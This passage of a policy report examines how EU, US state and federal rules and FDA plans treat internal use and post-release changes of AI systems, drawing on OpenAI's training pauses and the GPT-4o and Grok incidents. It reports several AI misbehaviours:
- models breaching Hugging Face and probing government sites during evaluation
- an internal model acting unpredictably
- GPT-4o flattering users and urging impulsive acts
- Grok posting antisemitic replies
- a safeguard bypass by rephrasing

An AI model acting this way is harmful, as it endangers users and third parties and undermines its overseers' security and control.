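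The factual part of this argument is solid, but its legal basis is weaker because a recital can't override the Act's articles. Pistillo uses this principle elsewhere in the chapter to reject a generous reading of Recital 109, which seems to exempt anyone who only uses a model for science. A court could use the same principle against Recital 97, since Article 3 defines market entry as supply on the market. Under Recital 97, the duties for models should also "continue to apply" once a model becomes part of a system, which fits a model already on sale better than one that no outsider has seen.

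Under the same recital, the duties for models "in any case" do not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that summarises staff meetings would probably qualify. One that helps decide which employees to dismiss would not, because it affects their rights, and neither would one that a customer-support team needs to do its job. This exclusion may be a company's best argument that the duties do not cover its internal model, but Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote.

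The hardest case is a model used to help develop its successor. A developer could argue that its engineers would manage without the model, so it is useful to the business but not essential. That argument was reasonable when AI wrote an occasional function, but it is much less convincing if AI writes nine-tenths of the code for products the company sells. A model that only proposes experiments, most of which lead nowhere, is less directly connected to any product and might still fall outside the rules.

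The most direct official support for applying the Act to these models comes from the Commission's guidelines, which treat some internal uses as placing a model on the market. The guidelines seem to infer this from Recital 97, which excludes trivial internal uses. But that exclusion doesn't imply that all important internal uses are covered, because they might fall outside the Act for another reason, such as the lack of any supply. A company could therefore challenge the Commission's reading in court.

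### Internal use and the research exemptions

A developer might also argue that everything before release is development work, which Article 2(8) exempts. Pistillo argues that using a model internally already puts it into service, so the exemption ends when that use begins. On this view, if staff use Model M to write training code for its successor, the work on the successor may be exempt, but Model M is not, because it is already in use.

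If staff use doesn't count as market entry for a model, the model stays exempt even after the system containing it has gone into service. It is also unclear when the exemption ends for a model like Opus 4.6, which staff used while training continued.

Article 2(6) has no such time limit, but it exempts only models with a solely scientific purpose. A general-purpose model that also drafts contracts and fixes software plainly does not qualify. The exemption matters more for a model built specifically to do AI research.

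Pistillo uses REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, to decide whether such research is "scientific" or aimed at products. REACH treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. It has a separate category for research to develop products or improve production. By analogy, the Act's exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to behave badly to study the fault, but not a model meant to make training runs use chips more efficiently.

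The distinction by purpose is sensible, but the one by scale doesn't suit AI well. AI has no obvious unit of scale equivalent to the tonne, and Pistillo concedes that some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider. EU data protection law, by contrast, describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. Purpose can also be hard to determine, since a discovery about how models work may be used in next year's product.

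### What "in the Union" means for an American company

Even if internal use counts, the Act requires a link to the EU. Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union" in the definition of putting into service. If Model M's American developer has an office in Dublin, for example, it may be unclear whether that office is a sufficient link.

If the Dublin engineers start using the model in June, the link to the EU is fairly strong. The developer has made the system available for its own use in the EU, and the Act also covers deployers located there. The Act probably covers the system even if the model runs on computers in Oregon and the engineers only see its answers, because the Act also applies to foreign providers and deployers if people use a system's output in the EU.

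The link is weaker if only American employees use Model M and then send the results to Dublin. Pistillo suggests that the rule on output could cover this, for example if the Dublin staff use research that the system produced. But that rule refers to systems, so the Commission would also have to rely on Recital 97 to impose the duties for general-purpose models. Even then, it would have to explain how putting a system into service in America counts as placing a model on the European market.

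The case for applying the Act is weakest when only finished products that Model M helped to build reach Europe. If that were enough, the Act would cover almost any foreign company that used AI to design something it sold in the EU. A court would probably require a closer connection.

An American developer can therefore avoid much of the risk by not giving its European staff access. This would help little with Model M, because its developer plans to launch it in Europe and the Commission already expects the developer to assess risks from the start of training. The dispute matters most for a model that an American company never intends to release in Europe, and such a model also has the weakest connection to the EU.

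Kwon and Casper are more confident, concluding that Recital 97 would bring into scope most of the general-purpose models that companies use internally. They rely on the earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, so their conclusion is not independent support for it.

### Four frameworks compared

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules with SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill. They looked for three gaps: unclear scope, assessments tied to fixed moments, and regulators' lack of information. All four frameworks had all three gaps, to different degrees.

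| Framework | Does internal use count? | What prompts a new assessment? | What does the regulator learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably for systems, less clearly for models | The provider decides that a change is material | A general description of the company's safety process, and serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but "extensively" has no definition | A quarterly schedule and the company's own criteria | Summaries without the underlying test data |
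| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California | Similar summaries, plus a register of developers |
| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | The ban on non-compliant deployment covers only release outside the company | Mainly the approach of release | Code, data and weights, but only on request |

New York's rules on internal use are nearly identical to California's. New York also requires a large developer to file a statement in a register before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew the statement every two years. Officials can use the register to see which companies to watch, but not which models those companies use internally. New York lacks California's protection for employees who report dangers.

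The Senate bill would require every covered developer to hand over materials when the Department of Energy asks, arguably including one that uses its model only for its own research. But the main sanction, a ban on deployment, would not deter a company that doesn't plan to release anything.

The gap in timing is wider for internal models than for products. Customers want a version that stays the same for a while, so companies release updates at intervals, and regulators can review the model again at each release. Employees don't need that stability, so a company may retrain an internal model on its own code every week, or split it into several variants that develop separately. The EU's Code of Practice handles such changes better than a fixed review schedule would, because it treats new tools and extra computation during use as possible reasons to update an assessment. But the provider decides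 whether a change is important enough to require an update.

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs information about a model to show that the law covers it, but may have no power to demand that information until it has shown that the law applies. If a model stays inside the company, EU authorities would mainly see the company's general safety framework, because the detailed report on a model is due only when the model enters the market.

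This circular problem is easier to solve than this suggests, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model and officials can write to all of them. The AI Office also gained its power to demand information after Kwon and Casper had finished their comparison. Officials still can't easily tell whether the companies' answers leave something out.

### OpenAI's pauses and stage reviews

During limited staff use at OpenAI in 2026, the long-running model described above behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had not predicted. Without a legal duty to act, OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored access for a limited group of staff.

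The break-in at Hugging Face in July led to a much broader interruption. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restarted them as it judged each one safe. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that for two weeks it had also paused reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

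One reason was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, regardless of release plans. This company rule is triggered by what a model can do, and it applies at a stage when most laws impose no requirements.

OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects the responsible teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the monitored work, and reported that the new security standards had caused great cost and delay to its research. This evidence is useful in the debate over regulatory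 burdens, although it comes from a company responding to an emergency rather than complying with a routine rule.

In September a research model gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. The company said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Training restarted on 1 October after 11 days (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026), so the pause must have begun around 20 September. But Condon's report of 26 September presented it as a decision from the day before, which made it hard for outsiders to tell when the pause had begun.

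During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal.

In November it set out its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the priority is to contain the model, and frontier training now runs without live internet access. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. Once staff are using the model, the company tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, and monitors it closely.

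Internal use at OpenAI now has a clear starting date, because these reviews require somebody to approve a model's move from research to staff use. This weakens one objection to regulating internal use, which is that nobody can tell when it begins. Other companies could probably identify a similar moment if a law required it.

But OpenAI wrote the rules, carries out the reviews and can change both. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, is also narrower. The framework covers models deployed externally and, for risks from models that circumvent oversight, "in some cases internally". SB 53 gives circumvention as only one example of the internal risks a developer must manage. Read literally, the framework leaves out other internal risks, such as an employee misusing a model.

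### Whether internal use should trigger duties

Supporters of regulation point out that harm can occur before release. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. Kwon and Casper add that a company using its best model internally to speed up research is deciding how soon the public will face more capable systems, and that nobody outside the company can examine that decision.

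The Hugging Face break-in is the most obvious example of early harm, but a duty that began with internal use might have missed it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were taking part in an internal security evaluation with reduced safeguards, not doing ordinary work for staff. A duty to secure any model from the start of training would have covered the accident. The long-running model is a better example for a duty that begins when staff start using a model, though OpenAI reported no major damage from it.

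Opponents argue that a legal assessment of each model version a company tries would slow research and discourage useful experiments. They also argue that internal use can reveal faults that tests miss, since no fixed set of tests can anticipate every failure. OpenAI found the long-running model's faults because a few closely monitored employees were using it. If the first day of staff use brought all the duties of a public launch, a developer might skip internal use and discover the same faults only after customers were using the model.

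Kwon and Casper reply that companies already have to manage these risks when they sell a model, so a comparable internal model should meet the same security and safety requirements. This argument is persuasive for a model that will be released, since the developer would only be doing the work earlier. It is less persuasive for a model that changes every week or is never released, because the work would be additional. Some release duties, such as giving information to companies that build on the model, would also make no sense for a model that only staff use.

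The second worry is that trade secrets could leak, a risk that the 2023 reporting rules also carried. Kwon and Casper acknowledge this risk, but note that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies routinely handle confidential information. They suggest using trusted intermediaries with secure premises and qualified staff, which would take time and money to set up. They also argue that leaving companies alone creates security risks, because strong protection slows development and companies are competing to move quickly.

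The hardest objection is that officials may be unable to check compliance. Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to define when a company's duties begin. The first depends on what the model does, for instance whether the company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This targets the right cases, but the regulator has to rely on the company's description of how it uses the model. The second depends on how much computation the company has used to run the model. Records of chip use are easier to audit, but a month of translating documents could count for as much as a month of designing new models.

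Kwon and Casper also propose permanent logs of changes and incidents, with inspections, and fuller reports that include the test data behind a company's conclusions. Executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems could be personally liable. A regulator could also block a company's public releases until its internal use complied with the law. This would work only against companies that have something to release. These penalties depend on somebody discovering the violation, so Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential.

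OpenAI now wants governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. This shows that at least one large developer finds such rules tolerable, but OpenAI also has an interest in them because it has already paid for many of the precautions and its competitors may not have. Condon reported that President Trump told reporters during the September pause that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

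As a compromise between a full assessment and no duty, a law could require a developer to tell the regulator when it approves a model for general staff use and to keep the evidence behind that decision. This would not stop a dishonest company, but it would give inspectors a date, a named model and a document to compare with what employees say. The extra work would be small for a company that already reviews models before approving them.

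## Systems that change after release: the EU rules and two chatbot updates

OpenAI reviews a model when staff start using it and when the company releases it to the public, but companies keep changing their products after both steps. EU law has detailed rules for changes to high-risk systems, and much looser ones for general-purpose models and the chatbots that companies build on them.

### What can change in a released system

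Only some updates involve training the model again:

| Kind of change | Example | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous learning | A fraud filter adjusts itself after each confirmed fraud | The model |
| Periodic retraining | A lender retrains its scoring model every month on recent loans | The model |
| New instructions | A company rewrites the text that tells its chatbot how to behave | The surrounding system |
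| Added tools or memory | A chatbot gains the ability to send emails or recall earlier conversations | The surrounding system |
| Altered safeguards | A company loosens the filter that blocks dangerous requests | Usually the system, but the model if the company trains it to refuse less |
| Better methods of use | Users discover a way of phrasing questions that gets better answers | Neither |

A chatbot's system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company adds to the start of every conversation. An employee can rewrite it in minutes.

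Better ways of using an AI system are the hardest to regulate, because nobody has altered the product. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards only by rephrasing their requests.

CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. Its paper *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) also considers changes in the organisation that uses a system. For instance, a bank might stop having a loan officer check the system's rejections. The software would be the same, but more of its mistakes would reach customers.

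In continuous learning, strictly defined, a model's weights keep changing while people use it. ChatGPT did not work this way in 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes separate updates to the GPT-4o model, including five major ones in about a year. For each, the company trained the model further, tested the result and then replaced the old version. Users' ratings of answers could influence the model only through the next round of training. A chatbot with memory can seem to learn from a conversation by storing notes, without any change to its weights.

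CERRE likewise describes frequent updates as normal across the industry. It discusses systems learning directly from users mainly as something the law has to allow for. There appears to be little public evidence on how many specialised systems, such as fraud filters, learn continuously.

### When a high-risk system needs a new assessment

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change after release is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with the same customer.

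The Act doesn't specify how large the effect on compliance must be. Recital 128 refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, but Article 3(23), which prevails over the recital, requires that compliance actually be affected. A provider that moves its system to a new operating system and finds in tests that nothing relevant has changed therefore probably doesn't need a new assessment. The effect need not be harmful, so an upgrade that makes a system more accurate could also count.

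CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department starts using the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a tool that analyses video recordings of candidates. Together, these changes are likely to be a substantial modification unless they were foreseen in the original assessment.

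Each of these changes would be harder to classify on its own. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past twelve months of applications, or lower the score candidates need for the shortlist. The seller might replace the general-purpose model inside the product with a newer one. Lowering the score is probably the least likely to count, if the seller provided that setting and assessed its range of possible values. Replacing the model is probably the most likely, because it could alter every ranking.

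A new assessment is less burdensome than it sounds, because for most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit, the provider carries it out itself. CERRE notes that under the Commission's guide to product rules, a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on anything the modification doesn't affect. But self-assessment means that no outsider routinely checks a provider's decision that a change was too small to require a new assessment.

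The European Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, but none appear to have been published by early December 2026. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk. CERRE recommends lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications. It suggests following the method of the draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products that defines substantial modification in a similar way. That guidance includes worked examples and factors such as whether a software update makes new kinds of attack possible.

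### Learning within limits set in advance

Under Article 43(4), certain changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not require a new assessment. Without this exemption, a system that learned every day might need a new assessment every day. The provider must have determined the changes at the time of the initial assessment, described them in the technical documentation and listed them in the instructions for use. American regulators use a comparable method for medical devices.

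Monthly retraining may not count as continuing to learn. The recital describes systems that continue to learn as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", but with monthly retraining, engineers may choose the data each time and approve the result. The distinction should rarely matter, because under Article 3(23) a change that the provider planned in the initial assessment is not a substantial modification.

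Providers can save work later by planning for a wide range of changes at the start, but they then have to show that the system would meet the requirements throughout that range. For example, a company that wants to let a system's accuracy fall to 75% must show that it would still meet the requirements when it is wrong a quarter of the time.

Systems that keep learning can also reinforce their own mistakes. Suppose a credit-scoring system wrongly rates self-employed people as bad risks and the bank rejects them. They never get a chance to repay a loan, so the next month's training data contains no evidence of the mistake. Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate such feedback loops or reduce the risk as far as possible. The bank could lend to a small random sample of the applicants whom the system would narrowly reject, and include their repayment records in the training data.

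Article 72 requires the provider to monitor a high-risk system throughout its life and check that it still complies. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. The system must automatically log events that help identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification. A provider with reason to think that its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in some cases, such as a death.

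Providers were due to get a binding template for their monitoring plans by February 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, Commission guidance will replace the template. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the requirements for listed high-risk uses take effect.

### A credit-scoring system in its seventh month

Suppose a software company launches a credit-scoring system in January 2028, and a bank in the EU uses it to decide who gets a personal loan, which is a high-risk use. The company retrains the system every month on the latest repayment records. In the initial assessment, the company set two limits. The system must correctly predict whether borrowers will repay in at least 88% of test cases, and its accuracy for any age group must be no more than three percentage points below the average.

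| Month | Accuracy | Largest shortfall for an age group | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 90.1% | 1.4 points | Yes |
| March | 89.8% | 1.9 points | Yes |
| May | 89.2% | 2.3 points | Yes |
| June | 88.6% | 2.7 points | Yes |
| July | 87.3% | 3.8 points | No |

Every retraining until June is a predetermined change, so the company doesn't need a new assessment, even though the June version is noticeably worse than the January one.

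If the company tests the July version before installing it, it can reject that version and leave the June one running. The system in use then hasn't changed, so there is no substantial modification. But the company must keep monitoring the June version, because whatever spoiled the July retraining, such as a sudden rise in unemployment, may also make the June version's predictions less accurate. Such a decline isn't a change to the system under Article 3(23), but it can still put the system in breach of the accuracy requirements.

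Now suppose the July version goes live automatically and the company discovers the problem a week later. The exception for predetermined changes doesn't apply, because the system's performance is outside the limits. The change is a substantial modification only if it also affects compliance. It almost certainly does, because the accuracy the company declared in the instructions is now wrong, and the larger shortfall for one age group may be discriminatory.

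The company must act immediately and inform the bank. The quickest remedy is probably to restore the June version, if it still performs within the limits. To keep the July version, the company must first complete a new conformity assessment, which the system may fail.

Neither remedy helps people whom the bank wrongly rejected during that week. If the errors breached EU anti-discrimination law, the company may also have to report a serious incident.

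### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a customer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or makes a substantial modification. It also becomes the provider if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the bank retrained the credit-scoring system on its customers' social media posts, it would probably become the provider. The software company would no longer be the provider of that version, though it would normally have to help the bank comply. If the bank only followed the company's plan for monthly retraining, it would probably remain a deployer.

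The original provider may not know that this has happened. According to CERRE, the Act does not directly require customers to tell the original provider about a modification. A company that supplies a system to thousands of customers over the internet may also be unable to monitor what they do with it.

A system's purpose can change without anybody deciding to change it. CERRE describes an employer that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. Personnel officers start using it to summarise CVs, and some then ask it to compare candidates. It is unclear when the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. New tools make this harder to determine, because an assistant that can plan and act on its own might begin ranking candidates as part of a broader task. Article 25 is poorly suited to this, since it is written for cases where somebody has modified the purpose.

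### Updates to general-purpose models

General-purpose models don't undergo a conformity assessment, so there is no officially assessed version to compare an update with. The Commission treats a model as having a single life cycle, so an update by the original provider is not a new market entry, and the provider's existing duties continue. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that a significant modification by another company is the exception.

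A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if it significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The European Commission assumes this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original, and its *General FAQ* says such cases are exceptional. The new provider has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

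Model M took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A third of that is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than six times the amount at which the Act presumes that an entire model poses systemic risk.

Much smaller modifications can be dangerous. Suppose Model M's developer trained it on 60 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each token takes about the same computation in later training, an outside company would need more than 20 trillion tokens to exceed the amount in the guide. A company that wanted to weaken the model's safeguards might use only 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. This would take about 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP, one two-millionth of the amount in the guide. A single A100 chip could perform that many operations in about 30 hours at its full rated speed.

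The guide also has an odd result when the modifier doesn't know how much computation the original took and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is then a third of 10^25 FLOP, one-twentieth of the figure for Model M. A company that used 10^25 FLOP to modify Model M would therefore become a provider if it couldn't estimate the original's computation, but not if it knew the correct figure.

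A high threshold protects the many small companies that adapt models for harmless purposes. But it is a poor measure of risk, because a little training can remove an important safeguard. The guidelines aren't binding, so the AI Office could argue that a much smaller modification was significant, though a company that had relied on them would have a reasonable defence.

The Code of Practice's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) has more specific rules for updates by the original provider, but it applies only to models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. Signatories must update their risk assessment if the model's abilities change materially, for example because of further training, new tools or more computation during use. A material change in how people use the model, or a serious incident, can also require an updated assessment. If a signatory changes the model deliberately, it must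 finish the assessment before releasing the new version. It must also generally send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months.

These rules cover more kinds of change than the guide for outside modifiers does, including some that don't alter the weights. But the provider decides which changes are material, the same weakness that Kwon and Casper found for internal models.

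### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began installing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change rewarded the model for the kinds of answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

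The new version had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch specifically measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI launched the version because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

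By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then decided to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, add tests for flattery and introduce an optional trial stage for some updates.

Current EU law would probably not have required a new assessment. ChatGPT is not a high-risk system when people use it as a general assistant, so the rules on substantial modification don't apply. GPT-4o was also on the market before August 2025, so its provider has until August 2027 to comply with the duties for general-purpose models.

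If OpenAI made the same update to a newer model with systemic risk, the Code of Practice would apply. A more flattering style is not an obvious change in ability, but the Code includes harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, so the AI Office could argue that the update was material. However, OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and would probably have concluded that no new assessment was necessary.

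California's SB 53 would apply to GPT-4o only if training the model had taken more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has not published how many it took. Even then, OpenAI would have to publish a new report only if it considered the model "substantially modified", and the risk assessment in that report would cover catastrophes rather than flattery.

OpenAI's trial on a small number of users raises another legal question, which is whether such a test counts as exempt development work or as deployment of the new version. CERRE notes that companies often test updates this way, giving them to some users of an existing product and comparing the results. It wants guidelines that allow these trials, since they help companies find faults before a wider release, but also protect the participants. Users who rely on the answers for medical advice, for example, face much the same danger in a trial as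 after a full release.

### The July 2025 changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend in 2025. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI's new instructions were to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

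Another change, to xAI's chatbot Grok, went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to other code had unexpectedly added a set of old instructions. One encouraged Grok to offend people who were politically correct, and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update.

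xAI said that it normally tested both new models and the complete chatbot, including its instructions. It did not explain why these tests had failed to catch the problem. If its engineers didn't realise that the update would bring back the old instructions, they may have tested Grok without them. Afterwards, xAI deleted the instructions, tested Grok again on the posts that had provoked the offensive replies, and added further checks before release.

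xAI blamed the old instructions and said the underlying language model was not at fault. The experts whom Czopek interviewed also pointed to the instructions, but thought that Grok's training on posts from X had probably contributed. xAI based its explanation on experiments with individual instructions, which is useful evidence, although no outsider appears to have repeated them.

Grok had failed in a similar way in May 2025, when it started to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions and promised to stop employees from changing them without a review. The July update suggests that reviewing deliberate changes doesn't necessarily catch accidental ones.

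Current law would be even less likely to require a new assessment for the Grok update than for the GPT-4o one. Grok's replies on X aren't a high-risk use, and xAI had changed the system without altering the model. The Code of Practice covers changes in how companies integrate a model into a system, but xAI could argue that a few lines of instructions were not a material change. SB 53 requires a new report for a modified model, but not for new instructions.

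The AI Act might still require a report afterwards, because providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. Whether Grok's posts counted as a serious incident would depend on whether they breached EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and on the model's part in the incident. Since the July 2026 amendment, the AI Office has been the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. This makes it clearer who would investigate but doesn't create a duty to reassess a chatbot that isn't high-risk.

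### Many changes that are small on their own

A provider could make dozens of small changes, none of them a substantial modification, and end up with a very different system. The text of the Act offers some protection for high-risk systems, because the requirements stay the same however many times the provider changes them. Suppose a recruitment tool loses 0.4 percentage points of accuracy in each of twelve updates. A provider that compares each version only with the previous one may see nothing wrong, but it would find a loss of 4.8 points if it compared the twelfth update with the version it originally assessed.

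CERRE suggests that the AI Office could introduce a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would create extra work. That work would be modest if providers kept the tests from the initial assessment and reran them on the current version. The Code's six-monthly reports already provide something similar for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but most other chatbots have no equivalent.

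Small changes can also add up across several systems. CERRE describes a hospital that uses one AI system to estimate the risks of surgery and passes its scores to others, including one that suggests doses of anaesthetic and one that decides when to warn nurses that a patient is deteriorating. The provider of the first system then makes a planned update that improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The update is probably exempt, but the same score may now mean something different, so the warning system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

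Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions between systems where relevant, but the provider of the risk scores may not know which other systems use them. The hospital is better placed to notice the problem because it connected the systems.

Opponents of frequent reassessment can reply that monitoring and incident reporting deal with whatever the initial assessment misses. The two chatbot cases partly support this argument. OpenAI identified its problem within three days and xAI within a day, and both could reverse the change. OpenAI's first remedy was itself a change to the system prompt, so a law requiring a full assessment before every change would have delayed the correction.

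But both faults were easy to notice, and users could publish examples. A loan applicant sees only one decision and can't tell that the system has become less accurate for people of the same age. Incident reporting may not help either, because somebody has to recognise the harm and connect it to the system. Monitoring can also mislead, as OpenAI launched a harmful update partly because users had rated it well. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable substitute for reassessment when faults are easy to see and reverse, but a poor one when errors are hidden or when anyone can download the model's weights.

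The duties in Articles 72 and 73 also apply only to high-risk systems. For an ordinary chatbot built on a model without systemic risk, most monitoring is voluntary.

### Model M's November update

Suppose that Model M's November update has three parts. The developer trains the model further, using 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1% of the original computation. It also adds a tool for sending emails and loosens a filter that had been blocking too many harmless questions about biology.

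| Part of the update | What it alters | What the developer must do in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The model | Update the documentation, and the risk assessment if abilities change materially |
| Email tool | The surrounding system | Consider whether the tool materially increases what the model can do |
| Looser filter | The surrounding system | Check whether the earlier risk assessment relied on the stricter filter |

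The one-third guide doesn't apply, because the developer is changing its own model. If it has signed the Code of Practice and any of the changes is material, it must finish the new risk assessment before the update ships. The filter needs the closest attention. If the developer judged the risk of biological misuse acceptable because the filter blocked dangerous requests, it can't assume that judgment still holds.

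The update could create more work for a customer than for the developer. Suppose a recruitment company has built a high-risk tool on Model M, and the high-risk requirements already apply. After the update, the tool may rank candidates differently, even though the company has changed nothing. If the company didn't plan for a new version of the model in its initial assessment, and the new rankings affect the tool's compliance, the tool will need a new conformity assessment.

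The recruitment company could avoid a sudden change by staying on the September version of Model M while it tests the November one. The Act requires a written agreement between the company and the developer, which could require the developer to give notice of updates and keep old versions available for a set period. Without such a term, the developer might withdraw the September version before the tests are complete, and the company might have to suspend its tool.

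## Medical devices approved together with their future changes

The recruitment company that builds on Model M may have to reassess its tool when the model changes. Companies that sell medical software in the United States have a similar problem, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes before a company makes them. The company describes these changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The EU AI Act has a comparable exception, but under it most providers of the listed high-risk systems assess their own plans.

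### Why the FDA needed a new method

The FDA authorises a particular version of a device. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. After a 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer must generally submit again before making any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or any major change to its intended use.

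This works for hip implants, which makers seldom redesign, but it works badly for software that improves by learning from new patients, because each worthwhile improvement may need another submission. Letting the software change freely would be risky, though. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed.

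The FDA proposed the plans in 2019. The first appeared in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress explicitly authorised them in December 2022. Under that statute, U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan. The device must also be safe and effective without any of the changes, so a company can't bring a weak product to market by promising to improve it.

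The statute also requires a company developing a similar device to use the version the FDA originally authorised as the predicate for comparison, not a version since changed under a plan. Otherwise, new devices could gain clearance by resembling software that no official had examined.

The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. It covers devices that use AI, although the statute applies to medical devices more widely. Its recommendations aren't binding, but a company that ignores them may struggle to get its plan authorised.

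### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For example, a manufacturer might retrain the model on more data of the same type, adapt the device to images from another make of scanner, or improve it for a group of patients covered by the original authorisation. The manufacturer should state how often it expects to update the device, whether the changes will differ between hospitals, and whether software will make them automatically.

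The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It covers data handling, retraining, performance tests and the update itself, including how users will learn about it. The manufacturer must set the acceptance criteria, or pass marks, in advance. The test data should be separate from the training data and generally come from different sites, since a model that has learned the quirks of one hospital's equipment may be more accurate there than elsewhere.

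A manufacturer with a plan still has to do the testing and produce the evidence that it would otherwise have sent to the FDA. But it keeps this evidence in its own records and avoids another review.

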